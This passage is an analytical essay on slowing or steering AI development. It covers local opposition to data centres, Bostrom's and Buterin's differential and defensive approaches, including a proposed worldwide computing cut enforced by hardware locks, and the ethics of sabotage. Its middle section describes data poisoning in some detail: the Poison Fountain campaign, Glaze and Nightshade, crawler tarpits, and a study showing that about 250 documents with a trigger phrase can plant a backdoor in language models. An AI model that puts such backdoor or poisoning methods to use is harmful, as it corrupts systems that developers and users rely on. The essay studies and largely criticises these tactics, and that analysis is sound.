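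Opposition to data centres has stopped some from being built, but there's no good evidence that it has slowed frontier AI development. That could change if companies run out of places to build. In July New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, and more than 300 cities, towns and counties have bans or moratoriums. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that some governments now adopt restrictions before any developer has proposed a project. Since a large data centre takes years to plan and build, a shortage of sites in 2026 would mostly affect models developed in later years.

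Grace argued in 2022 that opponents can slow a technology without understanding it, because obstructing something takes less knowledge than making it work. The data centre protests partly support her. But protesters who don't care how fast AI develops have no reason to keep obstructing it once a company meets their demands. Data Center Watch found that opponents worried mainly about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space. In July a House of Representatives committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If it becomes law, some residents will lose their main reason to object, and the companies will be able to build.

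## Speeding up defence and slowing the rest

Residents who block a data centre slow down everything that would have run in it, including programs for designing vaccines and programs for breaking into computers. Most proposals about AI's pace would likewise speed up or slow down protective and dangerous uses together. Some people would rather speed up the technologies that protect people and slow down the ones that endanger them.

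### The order of inventions

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this approach differential technological development. He argued that an imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but would be useless against a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere, since one violation would be enough to do so. He thought people could rarely stop a profitable technology for good, but could affect how soon it arrived and what arrived before it. In biology, for example, he recommended speeding up work on vaccines and sensors and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

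In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives an example of how much the order in which technologies arrive can matter. People didn't have to start crossing oceans before they had vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

Sandberg would speed up safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful (as carbon capture does for a power station), along with defences against it and substitutes for it. In AI, these might be, respectively, better alignment methods, more secure software, and a narrow program that predicts protein shapes in place of a general agent. He has less faith in bans, which he thinks work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, few people want it, and a single authority decides. Training a frontier model meets only the first condition.

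The principle doesn't specify which technologies are dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help with other threats and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Many people who now use his principle would call it the most important technology to delay.

### Buterin's two questions

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023. He called his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The d/acc research group, which studies Buterin's idea critically, describes the piece as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that d/acc is not simply a call to stop, slow down or go faster.

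Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a follow-up published that January, restates the core idea as a test with two parts:

1. Does the technology make defence easier relative to attack?
2. Does it do so without giving more power to a central authority?

Buterin thinks free societies last longer where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he argues, people live in constant danger until someone strong offers to protect them and then never gives up power.

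He explains the position by dropping one part at a time. People who care about decentralisation but not defence end up with a decentralised e/acc. Its supporters might prevent a dictatorship, but they have no answer to a world in which any small group can do enormous damage. (E/acc's argument from physics gives no reason to favour a vaccine over a weapon that uses as much energy.)

People who want defence but don't mind central control may end up with mass surveillance. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies to promote, because it makes rules easier to enforce. Buterin disagrees, arguing that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He cites the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic, which many scientists dispute. His better example is the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne.

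Buterin objects to a pause, which gives up acceleration, because delaying technology has huge downsides and whoever cheats most cleverly will get ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked so far with nuclear weapons, but doesn't think it can work for ever.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) reduces the test to two axes, defence versus offence and small groups versus big ones. This is easier to remember, but it changes the second question from one about central control to one about group size. An online encyclopedia needs a very large group of volunteers with nobody in control, and a home-made virus needs only a small group.

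### Filters, software flaws and open weights

Air filters pass both parts of the test. They work against viruses that nobody has identified yet, a school can buy one without asking anyone, and an attacker gains almost nothing from clean air. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends because buildings filter their air and 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket detector finds the virus and stay at home after testing positive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each case would normally infect three people and filters halve that to 1.5. If the 60% who take these precautions each pass on 60% fewer infections, the average drops to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks.

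Vaccines clearly help defence, but a few companies usually control the know-how to make them. Buterin wants open-source vaccines that any modern medical facility could produce. Openness also affects whether a vaccine is defensive, since an army with a secret one could protect its own soldiers and then release the disease.

Automated discovery of software flaws is harder to judge. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its maker searches with an AI and fixes what it finds, and then attackers search with an equally good AI. If each AI has the same independent chance, p, of finding any given flaw, the attackers will find 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws on average:

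| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the maker fixes | Flaws the attackers then find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

Better tools therefore help attackers until p reaches 50% and defenders after that, so the same technology could fail the test one year and pass it a few years later.

The table also assumes that the maker looks for holes before attackers do and that everyone installs the patches. A hospital may leave an old scanner unpatched for years, and publishing a patch can show attackers where the hole was. OpenAI's agents did both offensive and defensive work in 2026, first breaking into Hugging Face and later finding holes in OpenAI's own barriers.

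A company could give its flaw-finder to defenders first. That would help with the first question but hurt with the second, because the company would decide who counts as a defender. Buterin also recommends formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. This does better on both questions, since a sound proof leaves attackers fewer flaws to find, however good their tools are. But the proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify.

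Publishing a model's weights does very well on the second question, because afterwards nobody can control who uses the model. The first question is much harder. A clinic could run the model without sending patients' records to a company, but a criminal could retrain it to remove its safeguards. Buterin calls the need for retraining a "speed-bump". The benefits probably outweigh the harms if the model is weak. But if it could help design a pandemic, a single attacker might need to succeed only once, and nobody could take the weights back.

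The test has no rule for choosing between the two answers when they conflict. Verdon, who fears a large gap in AI power, would presumably give more weight to the second question, while someone who fears extinction would give more to the first.

### When attack and defence speed up together

Bostrom considered a technology neutral if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country develops it first. General progress in AI looks neutral in this sense, because a model that more accurately predicts how proteins behave can help people design both drugs and weapons.

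AI that speeds up attackers' and defenders' laboratory work equally can still favour one side. Suppose someone can prepare a new biological attack every 20 months, and each one takes ten months to counter, so people are unprotected half the time. If AI halves both periods, that share stays the same. But if five of the original ten months go on clinical trials and manufacturing that AI can't shorten, the defence will take 7.5 months while a new attack arrives every ten, leaving people unprotected three-quarters of the time. In software, faster progress could favour defenders if AI wrote repairs within minutes and computers installed them automatically.

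Slowing a dangerous technology can also delay the defence against it. Vaccine researchers need a virus, or at least its genetic sequence, before they can make a vaccine for it.

Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify. In 2023 he compared the concept of defence to that of freedom, which people still find useful even though they argue about what counts as freedom. This is a good reply if unclear cases are rare, but it is less convincing for AI, because most of the dispute is about general-purpose models, which are hard to classify.

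His other reply is that people can choose what kind of AI to build. He favours "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that keep responding to what their user wants, over systems that pursue goals on their own. In the longer term, he favours linking brains and computers more directly so that people can keep up. This might well reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, but it does little about misuse, since people who want to do harm could use the same tools.

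### Defences that arrive too late

Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They said d/acc would be a fine plan if strong AI were 50 years away, but that if it is three years away, and superintelligence another three, nobody will have rebuilt the world's ventilation or software in time.

This objection also weakens one of his reasons for optimism. In 2023 he pointed out that people had cleaned up smog and begun to repair the ozone layer, fixing problems that earlier technology had caused. Those harms built up over decades, which gave people time to respond, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to develop a fix.

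Buterin replied by asking what he would support if the danger were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He distrusts most AI regulation because legislators design it around current technology. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

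His first choice is liability, which lets people sue over harm however the technology changes. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what the AI does and would demand products that don't expose them to lawsuits. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster, so he would also make developers and the companies that run AI services liable. The more control they keep over a model, the more they would owe.

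More unusually, he suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security, but it might also punish victims. A rule that applied only to owners who had neglected basic precautions would be fairer, though it would put less pressure on other owners.

No form of liability works well for disasters that would cost more than a company could pay, and after human extinction there would be no one to sue.

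### The worldwide computing cut

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. They would do this only at a critical moment, such as when near-superintelligent AI began doing things that risked a catastrophe.

One way to prepare is to register AI hardware and verify its location. Buterin also describes a more advanced method, in which makers would fit each industrial AI machine with a secure chip that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures from three international bodies every week. At least one body would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies couldn't spare a favoured army or company while shutting down everyone else. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

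If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a 90% cut would set it back 3.3 years, and a 99% cut would set it back 6.6 years. AI itself would be set back less, because researchers would keep the better methods they had found in the meantime.

Preparation would have to start years in advance, because machines already in use have no lock. By the same arithmetic, if every new machine had one from the beginning of 2027, unlocked machines wouldn't fall to a tenth of the total until spring 2030. Before then, withholding the signatures couldn't achieve even a 90% cut. A country that made its own chips without locks would delay that date further.

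A critic quoted by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be very hard, but thought it would be easier than other pauses because the hardware would enforce it. Governments, he argued, would therefore make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. He has a point, because giving up an advantage is easier before anyone knows who will have it, but governments would still have to agree on the hardware locks.

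The cut also does badly on Buterin's second question. Because every machine needs all three signatures, any one body could stop them all. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance that at least one would refuse would be about 14%. The all-or-nothing rule makes it hard to favour anyone, but the three bodies would still be a central authority with enormous power.

The cut would also do more harm than an ordinary pause, because it would take away most of the AI that doctors already use, while a limit on training would leave it in place. When the signatures resumed, all the idle machines would restart at once, an extreme form of the overhang problem.

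Still, Bostrom's plan for a short, late pause depends on somebody being able to stop everyone at the right moment, and Buterin's locks would make that possible. Buterin wants the locks to apply equally to every country. He rejects the proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should win the race and then force China to accept limits.

Buterin calls both liability and the cut temporary stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. They are meant to give people time to build defences. He claims that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That seems too optimistic, since Covid vaccines, perhaps the best recent example, took less than a year instead of the usual ten.

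### Who has taken it up

Buterin's community adopted d/acc first. Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a one-day summit on it in November 2024. Buterin appeared with the economist Robin Hanson in the closing session, *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, has a related programme called def/acc. The careers charity 80,000 Hours promoted the programme alongside its interview with Buterin. The older principle is aimed more at officials. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it could guide governments in funding research and regulating technology.

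By January 2025 Buterin could cite progress on open-source vaccines, cheap medical imaging and cryptographic proofs that let people prove facts about themselves without revealing who they are. He also included prediction markets and Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts. Much of this work began before he coined the term d/acc, and some of the people doing it had never heard the term. His fund Balvi, for example, was already paying for open-source research on airborne disease. These projects show that people can build such defences, though d/acc may not be why they did.

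Defensive work is hard to fund because nobody can charge for preventing an epidemic that never happened. Under Buterin's latest proposal, which he calls deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time. He thinks people are bad at judging value in isolation, and cites a study in which participants offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000. AI models then estimate the comparisons that no juror made, and the organisers give the most weight to the models that best match the jurors. He hopes this will support work that companies can't easily sell. He admitted in January 2025 that the leading projects in most of d/acc's fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

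## Poisoning training data: what it can do to a model

A website owner or an illustrator can hinder AI by corrupting text or pictures before a company collects them. They can do this alone, whereas liability laws and locks on chips would need governments to act. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that language models train on so much public text that almost anyone can write something that ends up in the training data.

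Most people who poison training data have modest aims. An artist may want to stop a program from imitating her style, and a site owner may want companies to stop copying his pages. A few want to damage AI in general.

### Poison Fountain

The best-known attempt to damage AI in general is Poison Fountain, which its anonymous organisers made public in January 2026. Their website agrees with Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and declares that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism. Website owners who take part feed faulty material, including computer code with logic errors, to the crawlers that visit them. (Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically, in this case for AI companies.)

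An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The claim rests on that one source. The insider also argued that AI has spread too far for anyone to stop it, and that "What's left is weapons." If so, poisoning training data is an odd weapon to choose, because it can affect only future models, and the ones people have already downloaded will keep working.

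Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for Poison Fountain's output in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They found 14 documents from the first half of 2026, all from the project's own server. They found one independent site running the service, but the archive had nothing from it. The developer had written 54% of the posts on the project's Reddit forum.

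The count of fourteen sites is a minimum, because others may be passing on the material without telling anyone, and AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect. Still, the organisers wanted website owners everywhere to join in, and there is little sign that many have.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Researchers at the University of Chicago developed two tools for artists in 2023. One of them, Glaze, is meant to protect artists from style mimicry, as *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) explains. It changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that lead an image model to associate the picture with a different style. If someone trains a model on an illustrator's watercolours that were protected with Glaze, hoping to sell imitations, the imitations should come out in the wrong style.

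Nightshade is more aggressive, because it corrupts what a model learns about a subject. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced it, suggests that Disney might use it on pictures of Cinderella. A model trained on those pictures without permission could then draw something else when a user asks for Cinderella. Fewer than 100 treated images can corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

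Other researchers soon found ways to undo this protection. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes a study which concluded that such tools give artists a false sense of security because simple image processing can defeat them. Artists are also at a disadvantage because they have to choose one form of protection before publishing a picture, and a copier can then try one method after another to remove it. Glaze's developers released an update that they said would resist some of the earlier attacks, but *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results in removing the updated protection too.

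A program called LightShed estimates and subtracts the pattern that Glaze or Nightshade has added to a picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) used LightShed to study pictures treated with one or both tools.

If such cleaning works well, it weakens one of the best arguments for Nightshade. Its developers reasoned that a company that could detect treated pictures would leave them out of training, which is what the artist wanted, but a company that can clean the pictures has no need to leave them out. Nightshade's developers also pointed out that any defence would have to work on millions or billions of pictures, so a company might decide that cleaning them all isn't worth the trouble. But someone who wants to copy a single artist has only a few dozen pictures to clean.

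Wilkowski doubts that Glaze, whose developers had Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in mind, would affect newer models such as GPT and Gemini. Even a perfect version would protect only the artists who used it, and wouldn't make AI less capable at other tasks.

### Traps for crawlers

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages crawlers should leave alone, but nothing forces crawlers to obey it. LWN, a news site about open-source software, distinguishes considerate crawlers, which follow such requests and avoid overloading a server, from those that take whatever they can. LWN uses its own robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out of its large mailing-list archives, which take a lot of server resources to serve.

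Some site owners respond with traps. In January 2025 a developer who goes by Aaron released Nepenthes, which leads crawlers into an endless maze of computer-generated pages. He wants the companies that run crawlers to waste money. In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, he says that each page they take from his maze uses resources they "will have to pay hard cash for". Critics object that this also wastes electricity. Aaron replies that AI companies will use enormous amounts of electricity whatever he does, and that resistance might save some by discouraging investment in AI.

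The traps do waste crawlers' time. Zhang and colleagues compared Iocaine, another trap, with an ordinary website of similar design. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. They stopped it in the trap after 1,500 requests, when it was still finding new pages and had 5,053 left to visit.

*Feeding the Crawlers*, an IETF presentation to a group that studies internet measurements, describes a larger experiment with a website for a fictional company. The site had practically unlimited pages and didn't try to slow crawlers down. In five months it served a billion requests, about 75 a second, and five crawlers made more than three-quarters of them. But the experimenters also had to pay for a server, and a crawler labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's AI models, overwhelmed it.

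Very little of this material seems to reach training data. Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a public training collection built from Common Crawl, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents. LWN describes Common Crawl as one of the well-behaved crawlers, so the best evidence of what the traps catch comes from a crawler they weren't mainly meant for.

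### What 250 documents did

Supporters of poisoning often cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to try to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a short phrase, and the behaviour was to write gibberish after it, which is harmless and easy to measure.

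The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

Earlier researchers had assumed that a saboteur needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The new result suggests that backdoors are much easier to plant in large models than people had thought.

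Souly and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor lasts when training continues on clean data. They gave a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. At first the trigger worked nearly every time. The backdoor slowly weakened with further training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The backdoors they planted in pretraining also didn't survive post-training. They caution that they tested this on fairly small models with a simple form of post-training, and that other researchers have seen backdoors persist in larger ones.

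*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) offers stronger evidence that backdoors can last. In models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights, a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived several stages of later training, including training by reward. That share is roughly 600 times what Souly and colleagues used in their largest model, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would last.

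AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI* summarised the 2025 result as "250 Documents Can Permanently Corrupt Any AI Model". "Permanently" leaves out the effect of the clean training. "Any" is also wrong. The largest model tested was probably much smaller than today's frontier models, and Anthropic says it isn't clear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. "Corrupt" is the most misleading word, because it suggests the model gets worse at everything.

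### Why a backdoor isn't a worse model

A backdoor is meant to leave a model's ordinary abilities intact so that the model's developers don't notice it. When Souly and colleagues gave a backdoored model eight standard tests, each score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. For someone who hoped to make AI less capable, that result would be a failure. The models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also matched clean ones on general tests, even with 0.1% of their training data poisoned.

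A simple example suggests why a few documents can create a backdoor but not a general loss of ability. Suppose 10,000 documents give the boiling point of water correctly, and a saboteur adds 250 that give it wrongly. The wrong ones are 2.4% of the total, so a model that learns what usually comes next will still answer correctly. If the company collects 20 times as much text, the share falls to about 0.1%. But if the saboteur's 250 documents instead contain a trigger phrase that hardly anyone else uses, they are nearly all the training text that shows what follows the phrase, however much other text the company collects.

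The errors in Poison Fountain's material are spread over many subjects, and each has to compete with correct text about its own subject. So even if 250 of its documents reached a training run, the 2025 experiment would give no reason to expect a noticeable effect. (Obscure subjects are more vulnerable, since there may be little correct text to compete with.)

It isn't clear how much bad data it would take to make a frontier model worse overall. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so their work doesn't show what effect it has. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Poisoning 0.1% of that would take around nine million documents as long as those in the 2025 experiment. That share didn't lower the small models' general scores in the experiment, but its documents weren't meant to lower them, so material full of errors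 might do more harm. Even so, nine million is far more than the 14 in Common Crawl.

### Filters, licences and training by reward

Developers already discard most of what crawlers collect. Zhang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through the public versions of three filtering systems. The table shows how much each system kept.

| Kind of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
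| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Poison Fountain did better than ordinary pages in two columns partly because the systems keep only English, and most of the ordinary pages were in other languages. Its code did even better. A public code filter kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, although about two-thirds of a sample of Poison Fountain's code contained errors. These filters test whether a document looks like good writing or working code, but not whether it is correct.

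This result is worrying for anyone who relies on public filters, but the companies that make frontier models have private filters, which Zhang and colleagues couldn't test. Models have also learned to program from collections of ordinary code, which contains many mistakes. Code in a standard training collection referred to missing libraries more often than Poison Fountain's code did (10% against 3%).

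Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the saboteur has to commit to the poisoned documents first, while the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. A company can also license text from publishers instead of using the open web, or use archives that predate a poisoning campaign, but licences cost money and the archives won't cover recent events.

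A commenter in an online discussion titled *Poison Fountain* objected that many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, which poisoned web pages don't affect. This is partly right. Reinforcement learning would tend to remove a bad habit that a model picked up from faulty code, because the habit would lower its score. But it can miss a backdoor if the trigger never appears during training, since the model then shows no bad behaviour to penalise. That may be how the 2026 backdoor survived. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, and companies still pretrain new ones, so the quality of their text still matters.

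### Costs, products and the frontier

Poisoning could raise a developer's costs, make a product worse or slow the development of the most advanced models. The evidence that it can raise costs is decent, but the amounts seem small. If fetching and storing a page costs a crawler's owner a thousandth of a cent, the billion requests in the IETF experiment cost the owners $10,000 in total, a trivial sum next to what AI companies spend on computing power. Checking whether text is true would cost far more than fetching it, so poisoners might raise costs more by making developers distrust their data.

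Aaron hopes that resistance will push companies to ask permission or pay for what they take. Blocking crawlers may do more towards that, without corrupting any data. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers.

There is also good evidence that false material can make a product worse, at least on narrow subjects. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up article ranking technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, the chatbots had almost certainly found the article by searching the web, because 24 hours is too short for it to have affected them through training. A company could therefore fix the problem by ignoring the page.

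*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl, and in some cases a major open-weights model could reproduce it almost word for word. DFRLab says the only fix for harmful content in a model's weights is to retrain the model from scratch. That seems too strong, since continued training on clean data weakened the backdoors in the 2025 experiment.

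Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares poisoning to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. The salt spoils a guest's tea but doesn't prevent the owner from building another hotel. Making a chatbot give worse answers this month likewise doesn't delay next year's model unless its makers lose enough customers or have to repeat a long training run.

There is no good evidence that poisoning has delayed a frontier model. The length of tasks that the best models can do kept growing quickly in 2026, after Poison Fountain began. It might have grown faster without the poison, but that is unlikely with so little of it in circulation.

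If poisoning became common, it would probably do the most harm to developers who can't afford careful filtering. DFRLab thinks open-weights models that draw on public archives without rigorous checks are the most exposed. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns that narrower systems, such as those in hospitals and banks, are easier targets than ChatGPT or Gemini. Frontier companies have the most money for filters and licences, so a successful campaign could widen their lead.

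## When sabotage of AI systems could be justified

Poisoning training data has probably not delayed any frontier model so far. This is a moral problem as well as a practical one for anyone who does it to prevent a catastrophe, because harming strangers for a greater good is justified only if it has a fair chance of achieving that good. Philosophers who write about lawbreaking usually set several other conditions too.

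### Protest, refusal, disobedience and sabotage

Civil disobedience needs special justification because it breaks the law, unlike standing on the pavement outside OpenAI with a placard. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change the law or government policy. This is still the most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. On Rawls's account, people who practise it accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general.

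Conscientious refusal is more private than civil disobedience. A pacifist who ignores a call-up for military service may only want to stay out of the war himself, without persuading anyone else. The closest equivalent in AI is an engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous model, though she usually breaks no law and risks only her job. Many liberal philosophers think private refusal has a better claim to legal protection than civil disobedience. Brownlee (2012) challenges that view in *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience*.

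Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), defends "uncivil disobedience", which is principled lawbreaking that may be secret, offensive or even violent. She complains that theorists turned the American civil rights movement's tactics, which were practical choices, into moral rules. Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) agrees, and adds that Rawls assumed a "nearly just" society, which 1960s America was not. One reader replied that Rawls chose that case because disobedience is hardest to justify there, and that he thought it much easier to justify where injustice is severe.

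Delmas also thinks people sometimes have a duty to resist. One of her grounds is the duty to rescue strangers from danger, which can require breaking a law against helping migrants in a desert. This ground best suits people who fear extinction from AI. But experts disagree about whether AI poses that danger, whereas anyone can see that a migrant is dying of thirst.

Sabotage can be civil or uncivil, depending partly on whether the saboteur acts openly. In 1980 eight Christian peace activists committed civil sabotage when they hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads in a Pennsylvania factory and then waited for the police. An engineer who secretly corrupts a training run commits uncivil sabotage.

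### What the machine breakers achieved

People who defend sabotage often cite the Luddites. From 1811, stocking knitters around Nottingham broke into workshops at night and smashed about a thousand knitting frames within a year. They were protesting against employers who cut pay and made shoddy stockings, and they often left other employers' frames alone. They had little against the frames themselves, which their trade had used for two centuries.

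In "The Machine Breakers" (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered across many villages could hardly organise a strike, but they could make a wage cut expensive by destroying their employers' machines. He thought the method worked about as well as any other they had, and some Nottingham employers raised wages for a time.

Sabotage was much less effective at stopping the machines themselves. In Yorkshire, Luddites attacked the machines that were replacing skilled croppers in finishing woollen cloth. The government sent thousands of soldiers, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men. The historian E. P. Thompson quotes figures showing that the number of mechanically driven shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, by which time about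 a third of the croppers had no work.

Farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines across southern England. The courts transported nearly 500 of them to Australia and hanged nineteen, but in many places farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Hobsbawm pointed out that many farmers had never much wanted them, because labour was cheap and a threshing machine saved little money.

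Workplace sabotage can be as mild as deliberately working slowly and badly. In a story that union writers liked to tell, Glasgow dockers lost a strike for higher pay in 1889, then returned and worked as slowly and clumsily as the farmhands who had replaced them. After a few days the employers gave them the rise.

In these cases sabotage worked best against an employer who could end it cheaply by granting a demand. An artist who wants a company not to use her pictures is making roughly that kind of demand. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence is asking companies to give up what they regard as the most valuable product in history, so the Yorkshire croppers are a closer comparison.

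### Six conditions

Rawls thought civil disobedience justified when the injustice is clear and serious, when sincere appeals to the majority have failed, and when so few groups have an equally good case that the legal order could survive if all of them disobeyed. Other writers add conditions that resemble the rules for a just war. Together they come to roughly this:

1. The act opposes a serious wrong.
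2. Lawful means have failed or would come too late.
3. The act does less harm than it is likely to prevent.
4. The harm falls on the people responsible.
5. The act has a fair chance of working.
6. The person acts openly and answers for it.

For people who fear extinction, the third condition rules out very little. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion would save about eight lives on average, so even a serious crime could seem worthwhile by this calculation. But nobody can tell whether a given act of sabotage lowers the risk by one part in a billion or raises it by the same amount, for instance by helping a more careless company. The fifth condition guards against such reasoning by requiring a real prospect of success rather than a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

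The sixth guards against mistakes about the other five. In the comments on the Crooked Timber review, one reader suggested never approving of a tactic you would object to if your worst enemies used it. Another answered that resisters may do things to tyrants that tyrants may not do to them. The second reader is right if everyone knows who the tyrant is, but in the dispute over AI they don't. An accelerationist who believes delay is murder could use the saboteur's reasoning to justify corrupting the safety tests that keep a model off the market.

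The table applies the conditions to five cases.

| Condition | Artist alters her own pictures | Site owner feeds junk to a crawler | Campaign corrupts shared data | Employee secretly damages a model | Stop AI blocks OpenAI's doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious wrong | Yes, to her | Yes, but small | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Lawful means exhausted | Not needed | Partly | No | No | Doubtful |
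| Proportion | Yes | Yes, if the junk is harmless | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Harm confined | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | Mostly |
| Chance of success | Low | Fair, for a modest aim | Very low | Low | Low |
| Openness | Possible | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

### The artist and the site owner

An artist who alters her own pictures before publishing them is probably acting lawfully, so she doesn't have to show that lawful means have failed. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, groups tools for doing this with tactics such as wearing make-up to confuse facial recognition. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggested studying "technologies of resistance" that give control back to people whose data others collect. *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, a French article, describes Silverer, a program by Monash University and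 the Australian Federal Police that lets people alter their own photographs to stop others from using them to make deepfakes.

Nightshade is harder to defend than Glaze because it can affect other people. In the same article's example, someone who asks a damaged model for a picture of a cow flying through space might get a handbag instead. That person has done nothing wrong, but the harm is trivial, and the company could have avoided it by asking the artist first.

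She can also be open about treating her pictures. If she posts a notice, a careful company will leave them out of its training data, which is what she wanted. Her case is weakest on the chance of success, since other researchers have found ways to remove the protection. But a tool that hurts almost nobody doesn't need a high chance of success to be permissible, just as people may fit a lock that a good burglar could pick.

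The site owner's case is nearly as good. He has published a file to ask crawlers to stay out, and a crawler that obeys will never see his junk data. Blocking the crawler is milder, and he should try it first, although some crawlers disguise themselves to get past a block.

What he serves the crawler matters more. If he runs a gardening site, a page about wombats who teach algebra will waste the crawler's time and mislead nobody. But a page recommending foxglove leaves in salad could kill someone if a chatbot repeated it, because foxglove is poisonous. The chatbot's user never ignored his request, so the crawler's bad behaviour can't justify the risk to her.

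### Corrupting data that everyone uses

Tanner, Vered and Cadman (2026), in *In the face of rampant AI, is ‘data poisoning’ a new form of civil disobedience?*, written for The Conversation, ask whether data poisoning belongs with older struggles against injustice. All three work at Monash. In the version that Stuff republished, they recall how Rosa Parks refused to sit at the back of a bus in Alabama, which led to a 13-month boycott, and how workers have broken farm machinery. They think people can view data poisoning as a modern version of such acts. With the reasons that the French article adds, the case runs roughly as follows:

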